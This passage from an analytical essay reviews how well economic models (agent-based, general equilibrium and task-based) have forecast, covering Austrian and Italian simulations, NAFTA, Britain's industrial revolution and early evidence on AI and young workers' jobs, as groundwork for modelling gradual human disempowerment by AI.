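Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of widely read or watched material that it produces. A modeller could use changes in these figures to estimate how strongly losses of influence in the economy and in culture affect each other. Data on resistance would have to cover what people believe AI is doing, how many others must act before a person joins in, and how easily a government can deter them. Opinion surveys alone would not be enough, because in Granovetter's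 example people hold the same opinions whether one of them protests or a hundred do.

Evidence on recovery is the hardest to find. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes the disempowerment visible in individual conversations from the more permanent and structural kind, and chat records from one period cannot show whether people would regain their independence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary. For example, a hospital could switch off its diagnostic AI for a week every year and record how accurate its doctors were and how quickly they improved. A modeller could run the same test in the simulation, removing the AI after 5, 10 and 20 years, and compare the simulated recovery with the real one.

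## How well have these models forecast?

The models of political influence, culture and delegation described so far have no forecasting record. Economic models do, mostly for quantities such as GDP, inflation and trade. Economists have tested these models over months or a few years, whereas gradual disempowerment might take decades.

### Four tests, from easy to hard

A model can pass an easy test and still fail a harder one:

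1. Reproducing known regularities. The simulated economy has booms and slumps of realistic size, for instance, or a few huge firms among many small ones.
2. Matching the data used to fit the model. The modeller adjusts the parameters until simulated GDP follows real GDP from 2000 to 2010.
3. Predicting data held back. The modeller fits the model to data up to 2010, then compares its output with what happened from 2011 to 2013.
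4. Predicting the effect of a policy or shock. The modeller works out how much difference a tax, a trade agreement or a new technology will make.

Most agent-based models (ABMs) have been put through only the first test, which is whether they reproduce observed regularities. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, observes that validation of large ABMs seldom goes further. He also points out that a great many models reproduce similar regularities with very different behavioural rules, so this test cannot show which rules are right.

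Suppose unemployment in two simulated economies averages 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In the first economy, each year's deviation from the average is a fresh random draw. In the second, 80 percent of the deviation carries over to the next year, and the new draws have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. The overall standard deviation is still

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}}=1$$

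so both economies match the facts equally well. Now automation raises unemployment by 5 points in a single year. In the first economy the increase has gone a year later. In the second, 4 points remain after one year and 1.6 points after five. The average and the standard deviation reveal nothing about how long the damage lasts, which is what matters for the claim that people cannot recover their losses.

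*Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment by Francesco Lamperti. He treated the output of each of nine simple statistical models in turn as if it were real data, then checked whether the best match among the nine was the model that had produced it. It was 44 percent of the time when he compared averages, 22 percent when he compared variances, and 88 percent when he used a measure that compares patterns of rises and falls. However, the right model was always among the candidates in this experiment, which economists can't assume when they work with real data.

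The second test is harder to pass, but a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any series. Economists also disagree about how to choose the parameters. Platt found that Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with data, were more reliable than the alternatives, but that no method was yet good enough to determine the parameters of a large ABM. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona cite a later comparison across 41 models in which no method was clearly best.

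Testing a model on held-back data makes it much harder for the modeller to succeed by adjusting parameters. But a model that forecasts well can still be a poor guide to policy, just as a barometer can forecast rain even though moving its needle does not change the weather. Mattia Guerini and Alessio Moneta therefore propose comparing cause and effect in the simulated and real data, for example by checking whether investment drives employment in both. The disempowerment hypothesis is about the effects of AI, so the fourth test is the most relevant to it.

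### A simulated Austria against simple statistics

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) applied the third test to an ABM in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Their simulated Austria has millions of people and firms in about 60 industries. They set it to match the real economy in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it up to three years ahead from each quarter, and averaged 500 runs.

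They compared the ABM with four other models:

- An autoregression, or AR(1), forecasts a series from its own latest value, and here it predicts GDP growth from the previous quarter's growth.
- A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts eight series together, each from the latest values of all eight.
- A vector error correction model (VECM) also uses long-run relationships between the series.
- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is the kind central banks use, with households and firms that plan ahead.

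The table shows the typical error in GDP forecasts, in percent, calculated from the results Poledna and colleagues report. The measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VECM | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| DSGE | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| AR(1) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| ABM | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| VAR | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |

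Three years ahead, the ABM's error was about half the VAR's, but the VAR did unusually badly. The AR(1), a single equation that uses only past GDP, forecast GDP as well as the ABM, which simulates millions of people. The VECM did better than the ABM at every horizon. Poledna and colleagues' claim that their ABM "can compete" with standard models is fair, and it was the first ABM to do so.

Most of the differences are not statistically significant, even the halving of error relative to the VAR at three years. The 39 quarters contain only three separate three-year periods, so three-year forecasts from neighbouring quarters mostly succeed or fail together.

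An ABM might justify its complexity by forecasting individual industries, which matter a great deal for automation, but the results were mixed. At a three-year horizon, the ABM's error was 10 percent smaller than a VAR's for construction, but 65 percent larger for information and communication and nearly four times as large for real estate. Poledna and colleagues also used revised statistics, some of which appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time.

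### Better forecasts, but from which mechanism?

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor to the original model and tests both on 38 countries, with forecasts starting between 2013 and 2017. The original model's GDP errors were 3 to 12 percent larger than those of an AR(1), depending on the horizon, while the new model's were 38 to 63 percent smaller. The new model also beat the original overall in 33 of the 38 countries. This is the strongest forecasting result described here for an ABM of a whole economy.

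The new model adds a housing market, more varied households and different rules for firms. Wiese and colleagues also fitted seven influential parameters to past data, whereas the original model's parameters came directly from statistics or were estimated separately. Because these changes were made together, the comparison does not show how much each one contributed.

The model forecast best, though, when its firms relied on common forecasts and ignored much of their own experience. One parameter determines whether a firm considers its own recent growth when it predicts demand. Suppose a firm expects its industry to grow by 2 percent, and its own record points to 10 percent. It plans for about 12 percent more demand with the parameter at 1, and 2 percent more with the parameter at 0. In all 38 countries, the best forecasts came with the parameter at 0. The fitting also switched off two rules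 that let a firm's own demand and costs influence its prices.

These rules might still matter for automation. In Dosi and colleagues' model, firms that adopt new machines grow by taking customers from their rivals. A rule that lets successful firms plan for faster growth could be important for predicting who owns the economy in 2046, even if it is useless for predicting GDP in 2016.

*Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* (Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti, 2025) adapted the original Austrian model to Italy, whose economy had a much rougher decade than Austria's. The model's GDP forecast errors were 33 to 39 percent larger than an AR(1)'s one quarter ahead, depending on the number of agents, but 14 to 18 percent smaller three years ahead. The model missed the debt crisis of 2011–2013 because its forecasts soon returned to the same average growth path whether the economy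 was in a boom or a recession.

Changing the number of agents made no real difference to accuracy. The researchers simulated Austria with one agent for every person and again with one for every 100,000, which would reduce the population to about 90. They suggest that the agents are too alike for their number to matter. All the agents share the same expectations about growth and inflation, and all the firms in an industry use the same technology. The agents also form those expectations with an AR(1) rule, which may explain why the model forecasts much like an AR(1).

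Di Domenico and colleagues then changed how firms plan production. Consider a firm whose customers wanted 100 units two quarters ago and 110 last quarter. Under the original rule, the firm raises last quarter's figure by the growth it expects in the economy, so if it expects 0.5 percent, it plans to make about 111. A naive firm repeats last quarter's figure and plans 110. A firm that strongly follows trends expects the increase to continue and plans 123. Using the naive or the strong trend rule for every firm raised or lowered the GDP forecast error by less than 7 percent at every horizon, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

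So the third test can have the same weakness as the first. If very different rules forecast GDP about equally well, a modeller cannot tell from a good score how firms make decisions. To learn how firms will respond to cheap AI, the modeller needs evidence about the firms themselves.

### Predicting a slump and its recovery

ABMs may be more useful in a crisis than in calm years. Hommes and Poledna argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that standard models usually simplify the economy around a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops through which crises develop. ABMs keep those loops. The Italian result shows that they can still fail to foresee a crisis, but modellers can also use them to test what happens after a known shock.

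One of these models accurately forecast the pandemic's effect on British GDP. *In and out of lockdown* (2021) describes the model, which simulates how closures in one industry spread to its suppliers and customers. In May 2020, Anton Pichler and colleagues used it to predict that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate, published that August, was a drop of 22.1 percent.

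Researchers often count the model among the successes of agent-based modelling, although it represents industries rather than individual people. Pichler and colleagues also had to supply estimates of the initial shock, including which industries would close and how far customers would cut their spending. The forecast therefore tested both those estimates and their account of how the shock would spread. A model of AI's economic effects needs similar estimates, but the immediate effects of a lockdown are easier to specify in advance than those of a technology still being developed.

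*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a more recent ABM of Austria. Its average error for annual GDP growth is 0.42 percentage points in normal years, but it had trouble with the recovery from the pandemic. The table compares its pandemic simulation with the real economy.

| | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, first year | −4.6% | −6.6% |
| GDP growth, second year | +13.5% | +4.6% |
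| GDP growth, third year | +2.6% | +4.7% |
| Peak unemployment | 9.3% | 12.8% |

The model reproduced about 70 percent of the initial fall in GDP. Two years after the start, however, simulated GDP was about 7 percent above its starting level, while real GDP was still about 1 percent below. The simulated recovery in the second year was almost three times as strong as the real one, so the paper is too generous in calling the model a "faithful transmission mechanism" for shocks. A model that overstates recovery this much would make lasting damage look temporary, so a simulated recovery from automation would be weak evidence that a real economy would recover.

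An accurate forecast of a slump can leave a model's assumptions about the long run untested. In one example from *In and out of lockdown*, half of all households expect income to stay 8 percent below its old level permanently, so expected long-run income settles 4 percent lower. Pichler and colleagues' accurate forecast of a single quarter supports their account of how closures spread, but it provides no evidence for the 4 percent figure.

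### Trade agreements and general equilibrium

Economists use computable general equilibrium (CGE) models mainly to predict the effects of policies, so the fourth test applies to them directly. The best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico, starting in 1994.

Kehoe (2003, published as a book chapter in 2005), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the predictions of three prominent models with what happened. The models drastically underestimated the growth of trade within North America. They also missed much of the pattern across industries, which is the detail policymakers use CGE models to obtain. Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, summarize earlier research as finding little correlation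 between predicted and actual changes.

The way modellers calibrate trade probably explains part of the failure. Most CGE models treat a Mexican product and its American equivalent as imperfect substitutes. The ratio of imports to domestic purchases is then

$$\frac{M}{D}=\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{p_D}{p_M}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where *p<sub>M</sub>* and *p<sub>D</sub>* are the prices of the imported and domestic versions, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The modeller chooses *a* to reproduce imports in the base year. If σ is 4, removing a 10 percent tariff raises the ratio by 46 percent. But if nobody imported the product in the base year, *a* is zero, and imports stay at zero however cheap they become.

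In later research, Kehoe, Kim Ruhl and Jack Rossbach studied products that countries hardly traded before a trade agreement. AI poses a similar problem, because a model calibrated to 2019 accounts contains almost no AI production to scale up. Lennox and Dixon, for example, could not work out from the accounts how important the new methods of working would become.

CGE models have also had successes. According to the Dallas Fed's summary of a talk by Kehoe, he thought such models could do a good job, and that international trade was the part economists did not understand well. His slides, Kehoe (2014), cite Spain's entry into the European Union as the successful example.

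Peter Dixon and Maureen Rimmer also got encouraging results with USAGE, a detailed model of the American economy. In *Validating a Detailed, Dynamic CGE Model of the USA* (2010), they used information from before 1998 to forecast the output of about 500 products in 2005. On average, their errors were clearly smaller than those from extending each product's past trend. The forecasts partly assumed that earlier trends in technology and consumer tastes would continue, which is reasonable over seven years of ordinary change, but the disempowerment hypothesis predicts a break in those trends.

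Later reviews have been more critical. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) conclude in *Quantitative Trade Models* that CGE models often predict poorly how trade reforms affect individual industries, though they think newer trade theory could improve the models. They also criticise the models for taking tariffs as given, when an industry's structure can influence the tariffs a government sets. Models of AI and political influence would need to include this kind of link between industry and policy.

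CEPR, a left-leaning American think tank, checked the official forecast for the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. The American trade deficit with South Korea rose from $13.2 billion in 2011, the last year before the agreement, to $28.3 billion in 2015, which the official model had not predicted. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because a CGE model predicts the difference an agreement makes if nothing else changes, and the deficit could have grown for other reasons, such as slow growth in South Korea.

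AI will present the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the labour share falls by 5 percentage points over the next decade, economists will have to separate the effect of AI from those of changes in trade, market power and taxes, so even a correct CGE prediction might be hard to recognise.

### From three years to thirty

Two very different models of a gradual process can give almost the same forecasts for several years. Suppose the labour share starts at 60 percent. In one model it falls by 0.1 percentage points every year, while in the other the annual fall starts at 0.1 points and doubles every five years. After three years, the forecasts differ by about 0.05 points, far less than existing measures of the labour share disagree, so three years of data could not show which model was more accurate. After 30 years, the first model gives a labour share of 57 percent and the second about 18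 percent.

The data needed to test long-range forecasts accumulates slowly. Testing 30-year forecasts over as many separate periods as the Austrian test used would require 90 years of comparable statistics, and the economy would change a great deal over that time.

In a short forecast, a modeller can also hold constant things that change over decades. Di Domenico and colleagues ran the Austrian and Italian models for 50 years with population and labour productivity fixed, and with firms buying machines only to replace worn-out ones. The banks' capital became negative as bad loans accumulated, yet firms could still spend money they didn't have, and the economy kept growing. In some Austrian runs everybody had a job, but real wages did not grow any faster. Such faults hardly matter over 12 quarters. The researchers stress that they built the long runs to study the model's behaviour, not to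 make predictions.

Productivity is fixed in these models, so automation cannot happen in them. Their forecasting record is therefore not evidence that ABMs with automation forecast well, even though both kinds simulate individual firms and households. Wiese and colleagues' survey of ten families of macroeconomic ABMs lists the family that includes Dosi and colleagues' model as reproducing regularities, not as forecasting.

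Models can still be useful over long periods if their main mechanisms are stable. Accounting rules will apply in 2050 as they do now, so a company that reinvests a large, lasting profit will keep acquiring assets. It is much less certain that the profit will last, or that firms will make decisions as they did in the 2010s. Past technological transitions offer a partial test of the models because they lasted long enough for profits and firms' decision-making to change.

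### The pace of AI is a forecast too

Every simulation of AI's effects also needs an assumption about how quickly AI will improve and spread. The modeller normally supplies this assumption as an input, so the results can be no more reliable than it is.

Even good forecasters find the pace of AI progress hard to predict. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, have underestimated it on some benchmarks. Benchmarks also measure only ability, so a modeller who predicted the scores correctly would still have to estimate how widely firms will use AI and how often it will replace a worker.

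Errors in these assumptions could matter more than most of the modelling choices above. The GDP gains in Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios differ by about 31 percentage points, mainly because their assumptions about AI differ. By comparison, the Austrian ABM's typical error at three years was 3 percent. Lennox and Dixon's exposure scores are also forecasts, and if they are too low, even a perfect model of the Australian economy would give the wrong labour share.

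## Do these models reproduce past technological transitions?

A modeller who simulates a past technological transition already knows how it ended. A good match is therefore impressive only if the simulation reproduces facts that the modeller neither built into it nor adjusted it to fit.

### Engels' pause

By widely used estimates, output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Allen (2009) called this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next 60 years, real wages rose by 123 percent, while output per worker rose by 90 percent.

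In Allen's model, inventions let each worker do the work of more than one, but the economy needs more machines, workshops and housing to take full advantage of this. Capital and labour are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. Suppose the labour share is 60 percent and an invention lets each worker do the work of 1.1 workers. With the production formula used earlier and no new capital, output rises by 5 percent, but the labour share falls to 51 percent and the wage falls by 11 percent, because capital has become scarce and its owners receive more for it. Once the capital stock has also grown by 10 percent, the labour share returns to 60 percent and the wage is 10 percent higher than before the invention.

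Capital catches up because its owners save. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landlords 14 percent of their rents, and assumes that workers saved nothing. So rising profits paid for more investment, which grew from about 6 percent of GDP in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. When Allen removes population growth from the simulation, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip and house.

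Saving by owners acted as a negative feedback that ended the squeeze on wages without political intervention. It restored the labour share only because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below 1. If AI raises that elasticity above 1, the same saving would push the labour share down further, though wages could still rise.

Allen chose the rate of technical progress so that simulated GDP matched real GDP at several dates up to 1913. He also fitted the model to the shares of labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860. Since the wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker, these choices fix how much wages grow between those two years. They do not fix when wages grow, and the model correctly shows wages stagnating first and growing later. The decades after 1860 are a harder test because Allen fitted only GDP for that period. The model reproduces the recovery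 of the labour share, but with larger errors than before 1860.

### A fall in the labour share that may not have happened

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) repeated the comparison with newer data and found no long decline in the labour share. He calculates that the share was 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860. Allen's figures show a fall from 56 to 44 percent over the same period.

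The difference comes mainly from prices. Economists judge whether workers are better off by comparing wages with the cost of what workers buy, but they calculate the labour share by comparing wages with the price of what the economy produces. Suppose a cotton mill sells 100 yards of cloth for £100 and pays £60 in wages. Machines double its output, the price of cloth halves, and the mill still pays £60. Its workers can buy no more bread than before, but they still receive 60 percent of the revenue.

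Something like this happened in Britain. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, notes that the relative price of a standard piece of calico fell by about four fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. Foreign customers got part of the benefit. British workers also bought cheaper cloth, but they spent much of their pay on food and rent.

Crafts accepts that living standards rose slowly, but he corrects the growth in output per worker from 46 to 39 percent, and Allen's own wage index shows a gain of 18 percent rather than 12. Other historians are more optimistic. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause. Allen thinks Clark's price index is worse than the older one in several respects, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data.

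These disputes weaken the test of Allen's model. If Crafts is right, the model reproduced a fall in the labour share that never happened. Allen also reports that the model works almost as well when he recalibrates it to Clark's wages. Because the model can fit two different histories, it is little help in deciding which one happened, and its fit to either is weaker evidence for its mechanism.

National averages also obscure how much the worst-hit workers lost. Mechanical spinning made yarn cheap, and the number of hand-loom weavers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Power looms then replaced most of them, and only 43,000 were left by 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this collapse "incontrovertible", whatever happened to wages in the economy as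 a whole. A model with one kind of worker, like Allen's, cannot show one group's pay collapsing separately from everyone else's.

### Running the British economy backwards

Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models of the period include several industries and foreign trade. In the 1980s, Jeffrey Williamson built an influential general equilibrium model of nineteenth-century Britain. He argued that Britain industrialised because productivity grew much faster in industry than in farming. He also tried to explain why the pay gap between high earners and manual workers had widened. But as Allen recounts, R. V. Jackson challenged the evidence for this widening in 1987, and the prevailing view became that relative pay had stayed roughly constant, so Williamson, like Allen, may have explained a change that did not occur.

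Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, used a CGE model to study trade and the growth of different industries. They calibrated it to the 1841 economy, then put in the smaller population and capital stock and the poorer technology of 1770. The table shows how many times larger several quantities were in 1841 than in 1770.

| | Historical estimate | Model |
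|---|---|---|
| Cotton output | 125 | 98 |
| Metal output | 14 | 11 |
| Farm output | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Cotton exports | 253 | 239 |
| Metal exports | 4.5 | 31 |
| Food imports from temperate countries | 7 | 15 |

The model reproduces output and cotton exports well, but overstates the growth of metal exports about sevenfold. The output results are not fully independent of the modellers' assumptions, because they supplied the improvement in each industry's technology. For cotton, they assumed that the real cost of production had fallen to about a sixth of its 1770 level, and the model then calculated how much more cloth people would buy. The model could hardly have tested whether machines lower the labour share, because most of its industries pay fixed shares of their value added to labour and capital.

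Two CGE models of the same economy can also predict opposite effects from the same change. In Williamson's model, population growth slows industrialisation, because cheap labour favours farming. Crafts and Harley (2002), in *Precocious British Industrialization*, use a modified version of their own model and find that population growth speeds industrialisation up. Extra farm workers on a fixed amount of land add less and less output, so people move into industry and Britain imports more food. In their model, if the population had stayed at its 1770 size, farming would have employed 29 percent of workers in 1841 instead of 22 percent.

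Britain's share of workers in farming was about 25 percentage points lower than normal for a European country with the same income. Neither population nor technology explains most of this gap. In the model, the share is only 2 points higher without Britain's lead in industrial technology. Crafts and Harley conclude that the organisation of farming deserves considerable weight. British landlords rented large farms to tenants who hired labourers, while families in much of Europe worked their own small farms.

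Suppose a family of five produces food worth 100, of which the fifth person adds only 5, and the wage in town is 15. The family shares its output equally, so each member gets 20, more than the town wage, and nobody leaves. An employer would dismiss the fifth worker, who costs 15 and adds 5. With the same technology, ownership determines whether the fifth person stays. In the simulation, though, the modeller supplies the pattern of ownership.

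### Retelling the history of one industry

Economists build some agent-based models (ABMs), called history-friendly models, to reproduce the history of a single industry. The standard example is the 1999 model of the computer industry by Franco Malerba, Richard Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Sidney Winter.

The simulated firms begin by making mainframes for large organisations. Successful firms can spend more on research, and customers tend to stay with a familiar brand, so one firm comes to dominate, as IBM did. The modellers then introduce the microprocessor. New firms use it to sell small computers to customers who never wanted a mainframe. The dominant firm enters this market but does not control it.

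Malerba and colleagues knew this history before they wrote the rules, and they chose parameter values that would produce it. The model shows that their explanation is coherent. It also lets them rerun the simulation with one thing changed, such as customers who care less about brands, and see whether a dominant firm still emerges. But it cannot show that the explanation is correct, because other rules could produce the same history. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) describes this problem as common to all modelling.

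The problem is worse because the computer industry has only one history. Suppose one firm takes over in 60 of 100 runs of one model, and in 30 of 100 runs of a rival model. IBM's dominance then favours the first model by only two to one, and by less if the modellers adjusted it to produce a dominant firm. To make a real prediction, they would have to fix the rules using the computer industry and apply them unchanged to another industry. Malerba and Orsenigo built a different model for pharmaceuticals, which is sensible because drug companies compete differently, but it means that neither model's rules were tested on the other industry.

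History-friendly models are mostly relevant to the ownership step of the disempowerment argument. They can show how a technology concentrates an industry in one company and how a later invention ends that company's dominance. They usually track market shares rather than wages, so they can't be used to check claims about the labour share.

### Computers and industrial robots

Statistics for the computer age are much better than for 1800, but economists still disagree about what happened to the labour share and why. Autor and Kausik cite official figures showing that the American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, but the series they use in their calculations fell much more slowly. The sources of wage growth they estimate add up to within about 1 percent of the actual growth. This close match is mostly an accounting result, because they take productivity, capital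 and the labour share from the same years as the wages they are explaining.

A better test comes from a model that Per Krusell, Lee Ohanian, José-Víctor Ríos-Rull and Giovanni Violante published in 2000, in which equipment such as computers makes skilled workers more productive and replaces less skilled ones. They fitted it to American data for 1963–1992, when the pay gap between graduates and other workers was widening. Ohanian, Musa Orak and Mengbo Shen revisited the model in 2021 with data for later decades. It still followed the pay gap closely, but by the end of the period its figure for the share of income going to workers rather than owners was 2 to 4 percentage points too high.

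Task-based models have a reasonable record on job polarisation, the growth of high-paid and low-paid work at the expense of jobs in the middle. Computers are good at routine tasks such as bookkeeping, which many middle-income workers used to do. David Autor and David Dorn found in 2013 that American areas with more routine work in 1980 later adopted more computers and saw faster growth in low-paid service jobs. Because the routine work preceded these changes, this is stronger evidence than a model's fit to the final distribution of jobs. However, the study was still done after the changes had happened.

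The evidence on robots depends on what economists compare. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that one more robot per thousand workers lowered an American area's employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and its wages by about 0.4 percent. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment. An area can lose jobs while customers elsewhere gain from cheaper cars, so researchers need a model to turn local losses into a national estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions about trade and spending.

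Part of the measured fall in the labour share has nothing to do with machines:

- **Measurement.** A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and statisticians have to guess the split. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that the method of guessing accounted for about a third of the published American decline.
- **Housing.** National accounts count rents as capital income, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-run rise in capital's share in large rich countries, after allowing for wear and tear. A more expensive house does not replace a worker.
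- **Market power.** Simcha Barkai found that the American shares of both labour and ordinary capital fell after the early 1980s while pure profits rose. If machines had simply replaced workers, the payments to capital should have grown.

These estimates cannot be added together, because they cover different periods and use different definitions. Market power is also hard to separate from technology, since software may help large companies outgrow their rivals. *Labour Market Concentration Since the British Industrial Revolution* (Kushnarev, 2026) does not make this easier, because it finds that British markets became more concentrated both when the labour share was rising and when it was falling, though more so when it was falling.

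A model of automation that reproduced the whole American decline would therefore probably be wrong, because part of the decline came from changes in housing and bookkeeping. Modellers who calibrate a forecast of AI's effects to the whole decline risk repeating the error.

### AI as a test under way

AI offers a chance to compare predictions with events as they happen, and the clearest early signal is in the employment of young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025, and there is no comparable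 gap among experienced workers.

A relative gap doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. If employment in less-exposed occupations stayed at 100, a 19 percent gap means employment in exposed occupations fell to 81. If less-exposed employment grew to 123, exposed employment could have stayed at 100.

The cause is also in dispute. When the first results appeared, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Comparing exposed with less-exposed workers removes the effect of interest rates only if rates affect both groups equally, and software companies may be unusually sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to control for other economic shocks. The Stanford institute SIEPR notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022.

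Evidence from France is less clear. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, and says the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT. But it concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because AI adoption by firms is recent and still modest. It also says some companies blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

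French companies themselves expect more change. In a survey of about 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the country's central bank, Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. The firms expected it to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario is compatible with small total effects and growing losses for one group, but so are the early stages of their more severe scenarios. Neither their model nor Lennox and Dixon's divides workers by age, so neither could have predicted the most distinctive finding so far. The next few years would properly test the models only if modellers published forecasts now for particular ages and occupations and kept the parameters fixed until the data arrived.

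### Wages, unions and votes

None of these economic models reproduces the political side of industrialisation. Crafts and Harley calculate that if Britain had held its food imports at the 1770 level, land rents in 1841 would have been 67 percent higher and wages slightly lower. This helps explain why landowners defended the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, but the model cannot predict Parliament's repeal of them in 1846. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory explains extensions of the vote as a response to the threat of revolution, but it does not simulate the wages and technology of the time.

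The table compares Allen's older estimate of the British labour share and Crafts's newer one with what workers were allowed to do.

| Around | Older estimate | Newer estimate | Political position of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 57% | 61% | Few could vote |
| 1800 | 56% | 56% | Parliament banned unions in 1799 and 1800 |
| 1830 | 50% | 61% | Unions became legal in 1824, but the 1832 reform left most workers without a vote |
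| 1860 | 44% | 60% | Many urban working men gained the vote in 1867, and unions gained firmer legal status in 1871 |

In the newer figures, workers received about 60 percent of national income both when they had almost no formal political power and when they were about to gain much more. In the older figures, their rights expanded after their share of income had fallen. Neither pattern fits a simple rule that political influence equals the labour share.

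Wages also rose before most workers could vote. By the price index Crafts uses, real earnings grew by 30 percent between 1830 and 1850. In the same period, Parliament rejected the mass petitions of the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men. Most rural workers got the vote in 1884, and the remaining men and most women over 30 got it in 1918. Union membership stayed below 2 million until around 1900 and passed 4 million just before the First World War.

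The long delay is a problem for using the labour share as a running measure of influence. It is still compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers eventually have to accommodate people whose work they need. British workers could strike and riot long before they could vote, and the reform of 1918 followed a war in which the state had depended on millions of soldiers and munitions workers. But if workers' influence took generations to rise after their economic importance did, it might also take a long time to fall. A country could then keep its elections and unions for decades after the labour share had collapsed, so early political data would look reassuring.

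One country's dates cannot show which change caused which. Researchers could learn more by fitting a joint model of wages, unions and voting to British data and using it to predict the order of events elsewhere. Germany would be a difficult case because it gave all adult men the vote for its national parliament in 1871, earlier in its industrialisation than Britain, but left much of the power with the emperor and his ministers.

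### Why people remained necessary

In all these transitions, machines took over some tasks, but the economy still needed people for others. Cheap machine-made yarn at first created more work for weavers. Power looms then destroyed the weavers' trade, but people still had to tend, repair and build the looms, and the growing firms needed clerks and managers. Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, while working-class families stayed at about 61 percent.

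Technology also spread slowly. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his engine. This gave young people time to enter new occupations, but did little to help middle-aged workers such as weavers. Computers spread faster but mostly did work that people could reduce to explicit rules, and industrial robots mostly did repetitive factory work. Neither could learn to do most of the new jobs that appeared.

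In the British estimates above, the labour share never fell below 44 percent. A model fitted to such data has not been tested on an economy in which people are unnecessary, and its parameters reflect a period when more capital usually meant more work for someone. Even if it reproduced every transition from the power loom to the personal computer, it might still be wrong about AI systems that could do both the old tasks and the new ones.

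The nearest precedent is the decline of farm horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could do nearly everything the animals had been kept for. This shows how quickly demand for a kind of labour can collapse once a substitute is good enough. But people, unlike horses, can own shares in the companies that make their replacements and vote to tax those companies, so we can't infer from the horses' decline what people would do in the same position.

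## Which assumptions decide the answer before a model is run?

No past transition shows how people would fare in an economy that didn't need their work, so models of such an economy depend heavily on assumptions. The table lists six assumptions that can largely determine whether people lose influence in a simulation.

| Assumption | Usual error | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| One household owns everything | Hides disempowerment | Separate owners from people who live on wages |
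| The state always enforces property rights | Hides it | Let a government or company cancel some people's claims |
| Government is fixed or benevolent | Hides it | Let policy depend on who has influence |
| AI systems are tools | Hides it | Let AI systems own capital, spend money and lobby |
| GDP or consumption measures welfare | Hides it | Report separately what people receive and what they decide |
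| Losses feed on themselves and nothing counteracts them | Exaggerates it | Add resistance, competition or new kinds of work |

### How a model can miss disempowerment

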